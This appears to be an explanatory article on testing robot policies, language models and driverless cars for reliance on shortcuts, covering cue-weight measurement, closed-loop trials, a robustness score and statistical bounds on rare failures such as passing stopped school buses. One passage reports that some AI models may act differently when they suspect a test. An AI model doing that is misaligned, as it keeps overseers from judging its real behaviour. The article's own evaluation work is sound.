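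Overall accuracy can hide many changed answers. When Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, Qwen3.8-27B changed 24% of its answers but lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, because its new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. They therefore report both the share of right answers that become wrong (the error introduction rate) and the share of wrong answers that become right (the error correction rate).

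A test that records only final answers would miss decisions that came close to changing. When the researchers added a wrong conclusion and the decision stayed the same, the probability of the original answer still moved by at least 10 percentage points in 32% of cases for the decision models and 51% for the general-purpose models.

### Vary how reliable each cue is

To measure the weight the robot gives each sensor, the tester dims the lights to make the camera less precise and adds dust to do the same to the lidar. The robot first estimates its distance from the shutter with each sensor alone, and the spread of each sensor's errors gives the ideal weights. The tester then moves the lidar's readings one metre farther away, leaving the camera image unchanged. If the robot's combined estimate moves by half a metre, the lidar has a weight of 0.5.

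| Camera error (standard deviation) | Lidar error (standard deviation) | Ideal lidar weight | Measured lidar weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 m | 2 m | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 m | 2 m | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The weight slope is the slope of the best-fit line when the measured weights are plotted against the ideal ones. Here it is (0.50 − 0.26)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.4, so the robot makes less than half the adjustment it should. The slope doesn't show whether the weights are too low overall. A robot whose lidar weights were all 0.2 below the ideal would still have a perfect slope of 1, so the tester should also report the average weights, which are 0.38 for this robot and 0.50 for the ideal observer.

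Estimating a slope takes many trials. For their ruler task, Xie and Alanwar ran 200 trials at each level of each cue alone and 250 for each of the 36 combinations, a total of 11,400 per model. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the slope.

The ideal observer can be wrong. In their experiment with recoloured objects, Xie and Alanwar tried to calculate the best answer from each model's expectations and its reading of the image. They checked the method on objects without a typical colour, such as cars, where expectations should hardly matter. Its predictions were off by up to 32 percentage points, so they didn't use it. A tester should check any ideal observer this way before treating a model's departure from it as a fault.

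### Record which action occurred

A success rate combines failures that need different repairs. Liu and colleagues tested whether π0.5 would respond to a changed verb in its instruction, for example when a robot had to move a stapler in a scene where it usually pressed it. In 100 simulated trials, the policy followed the instruction in 36, performed the scene's usual action in 52 and did something else in 12. The 52 habitual actions show the influence of the familiar scene and object, while the 12 other failures could be failures of movement. After the researchers repaired the training data, the counts were 71, 19 and 10, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer habitual actions.

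Emukpere and colleagues recorded separately whether SmolVLA grasped any object, ended near the requested one and held the requested one. When each object stayed within its own 8-by-12-centimetre region of the table, the arm ended within 5 centimetres of the requested object in 93% of trials but held it in only 37%. When objects could be anywhere on the table, the arm ended near the requested one in only 4% of trials. In the first test, the policy had probably been heading for the object's usual region. That test couldn't show this, and its results alone suggested that the policy identified the right object but often failed to grasp it.

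Testing new pairings of cue and place helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the warehouse robot's training included closed shutters in aisles A, B and C but never in D. The tester closes an ordinary shutter, without the photograph, 100 times across aisles A, B and C and 100 times in D. The robot stops 95 times in the first three aisles and 60 times in D. If its software reads the lidar equally well in all four, the difference suggests that the robot has linked stopping to the place. The tester can't try every pairing, and should start with those where the familiar action would do the most harm.

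### Let the system act

The steps so far can use single decisions, but in a closed-loop test each action changes what the system senses next. Suppose the robot stops correctly in 90 of 100 runs, but in 15 of those 90 it starts moving again before the shutter opens, because at close range the grey surface fills the camera's view and looks like empty space. A test that ended at the first stop would count all 90 runs as successes, although only 75 were.

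Closed-loop tests can also reveal periods when a robot acts without checking its sensors. Liu and colleagues' version of π0.5 predicts 16 movements at a time, enough for about one second. If a robot moving at walking speed completed such a sequence before checking its sensors, it could travel about a metre and a half after a shutter began to close. Testers should therefore introduce the cue at different moments, including just after the robot has started a sequence.

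A closed-loop test of a language-model agent gives the agent the result of each action and lets it continue the task. A test that asks for only one decision would miss any tendency to discount evidence more as the task goes on.

### GroundFscore

Physical robot tests are slow, so Liu and colleagues proposed GroundFscore, which estimates a policy's reliance on shortcuts from recorded data. It compares the movements the policy predicts for a recording with those it predicts for two kinds of edited copies. Null edits, such as adding an object away from the gripper's path, should leave the predicted movements unchanged, while causal edits, such as naming a different target, should change them by a known amount.

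R measures how much the policy responds to null edits, and S measures how much of the required change it makes after causal edits:

R = average of (size of the policy's change / size of the normal action)

S = average of (policy's change · expert's change / size of the expert's change²)

Here "·" is the dot product, which counts only the part of the policy's change that goes in the expert's direction. Both values are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the score combines them:

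GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

Suppose the warehouse robot normally plans to drive at 2 metres per second. A new poster on the wall changes its planned speed by 0.2, so R = 0.2/2 = 0.1. When a shutter closes, an expert would reduce the speed by 2, but the robot reduces it by 0.8, so S = 0.8/2 = 0.4. The score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.9/1.3 ≈ 0.55. A robot can't score well by ignoring its inputs, because ignoring both edits would give R = 0 and S = 0, and so a score of 0.

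Liu and colleagues found that removing π0.5's wrist camera made it harder to distract but lowered its visual score from 0.28 to 0.16. With eight times as many ordinary demonstrations, its average score rose only from 0.21 to 0.25, further evidence that the extra data did little to reduce its reliance on shortcuts.

The researchers also tested whether the score predicted failures on physical robots. Across 36 trained policies, the score's rank correlation with avoiding those failures was 0.72 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.86), where 1 would mean that both ranked the policies identically. Ordinary task success had a correlation of only 0.31 (interval −0.06 to 0.60).

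These results justify using GroundFscore to choose which policies to test further, but not to approve a robot. All 36 policies were versions of π0.5, made with twelve training recipes and three runs of each, so they were not independent. The physical tests also covered shortcuts that the edits were designed to find, and the score might miss other kinds.

For each causal edit, the method needs two expert recordings from the same starting position, one for the original and one for the changed situation. A policy that chose a different but equally good movement would get a low S. The calculation also leaves out causal edits that require only a small change in movement, although a small change can determine whether the movement touches a person. Since the policy never acts on its predictions, the score can't detect failures that develop over several decisions.

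### What can mislead a tester

When cues conflict, people may disagree about the right answer. Barua and colleagues avoided this problem by treating neither source as correct, but their approach gives no error rate. In Mukherjee and colleagues' *C3PO*, even people didn't always match the official answer, so some of the models' apparent failures may come from unclear questions or wrong answer keys. *C3PO* also used another model to judge whether free-form answers were equivalent to the official ones. A tester can ask several people to label each case before anyone sees the system's response, and report the disputed cases separately.

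A robot that fails on an artificial conflict might never fail at work, since no warehouse is likely to have a photograph of an open aisle on a shutter. The system may also react to signs of editing, so testers can use harmless edits made with the same tools as a control. Liu and colleagues also used real objects as distractors in their physical trials, so a policy couldn't pass by detecting image editing. The best check is a sample of natural conflicts from the system's own records, even a small one.

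A model may have learned a public benchmark during training, and Asadi and colleagues found in *Mirage* that just naming one could raise a model's score. Madaan and colleagues recommend using a model that has not trained on the dataset. Few outsiders can confirm that a commercial model has not, but testers can instead write new cases or change the evidence so that the published answer becomes wrong.

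A system may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, as newer Claude models may have done in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios. Mixing test cases into ordinary tasks reduces this risk, but it is safe only if a wrong action can't cause real harm.

### How many school bus stops are enough?

Even a well-designed test can be too small to find a rare failure. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of encounters, and the encounters are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

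p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well when n is large. For example, if cars obey the signals at all 300 stopped school buses in a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The table shows roughly how many stops without a failure would support a claim that the rate is below a given level.

| Claimed maximum failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
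| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 stops | 4,700 stops | 6,300 stops |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 stops | 47,000 stops | 63,000 stops |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 stops | 470,000 stops | 630,000 stops |

A large fleet could collect some of this evidence quickly. If each of the 2,895 Waymo cars in NHTSA's recall query met one stopped school bus per school week, the fleet would reach 30,000 stops in about 10 school weeks. Reaching 300,000 would take about 104, or nearly three school years.

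The calculation assumes that someone records every failure. Without the number of stops, Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March gives no upper bound on the failure rate. Even with that number, the bound would depend on what share of violations lead to citations. If only one in four did, 30,000 stops without a citation would put the upper bound on the violation rate at 1 in 2,500 rather than 1 in 10,000.

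Repeats of the same situation also add less evidence than new situations do. Suppose the 30,000 stops consist of 3,000 different situations, each repeated ten times, and the software always does the same thing in the same situation. The stops then provide only 3,000 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 1,000. A software update can also invalidate earlier evidence, as when Waymo's school bus fault appeared with a new release. Developers can replay old encounters with the new software, but a recording can't fully show how other road users would have responded to different driving.

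### What approval rules require

Approval rules for driverless vehicles generally require the vehicles to obey traffic law but rely on the manufacturer for much of the evidence. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The federal regulator, NHTSA, usually deals with driving behaviour once vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls.

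California requires a permit to operate driverless cars. The manufacturer must certify that its vehicles are designed to obey the state's traffic laws in the conditions where they will drive. Those laws require vehicles to stop for school buses, yield to emergency vehicles using sirens and follow police directions. The manufacturer must also give the emergency services a plan for dealing with its cars. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The law also requires that emergency workers at the scene be able to speak to a remote human operator.

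EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It lists police officers and emergency vehicles among the things a vehicle may need to detect and respond to. It also requires vehicles to follow national traffic rules, which would include any rules on school buses. Approval involves physical tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes.

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for sirens, police signals or stopped school buses, or specifies how many encounters a test would need to show that a car meets one. Adding a few such scenarios to a driving test would reveal common faults but not rare ones. A car that passed ten out of ten independent school bus scenarios could still have a failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

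An approval test could combine staged encounters with monitoring on the road. The staged encounters would vary the cues one at a time, for example by having a remote worker give a wrong answer or placing a second bus behind the car. About 300 independent variations without a failure would support a failure rate below 1% for encounters of that kind. To support a lower rate, the regulator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met on the road, how many they passed illegally and which software version each car was running.
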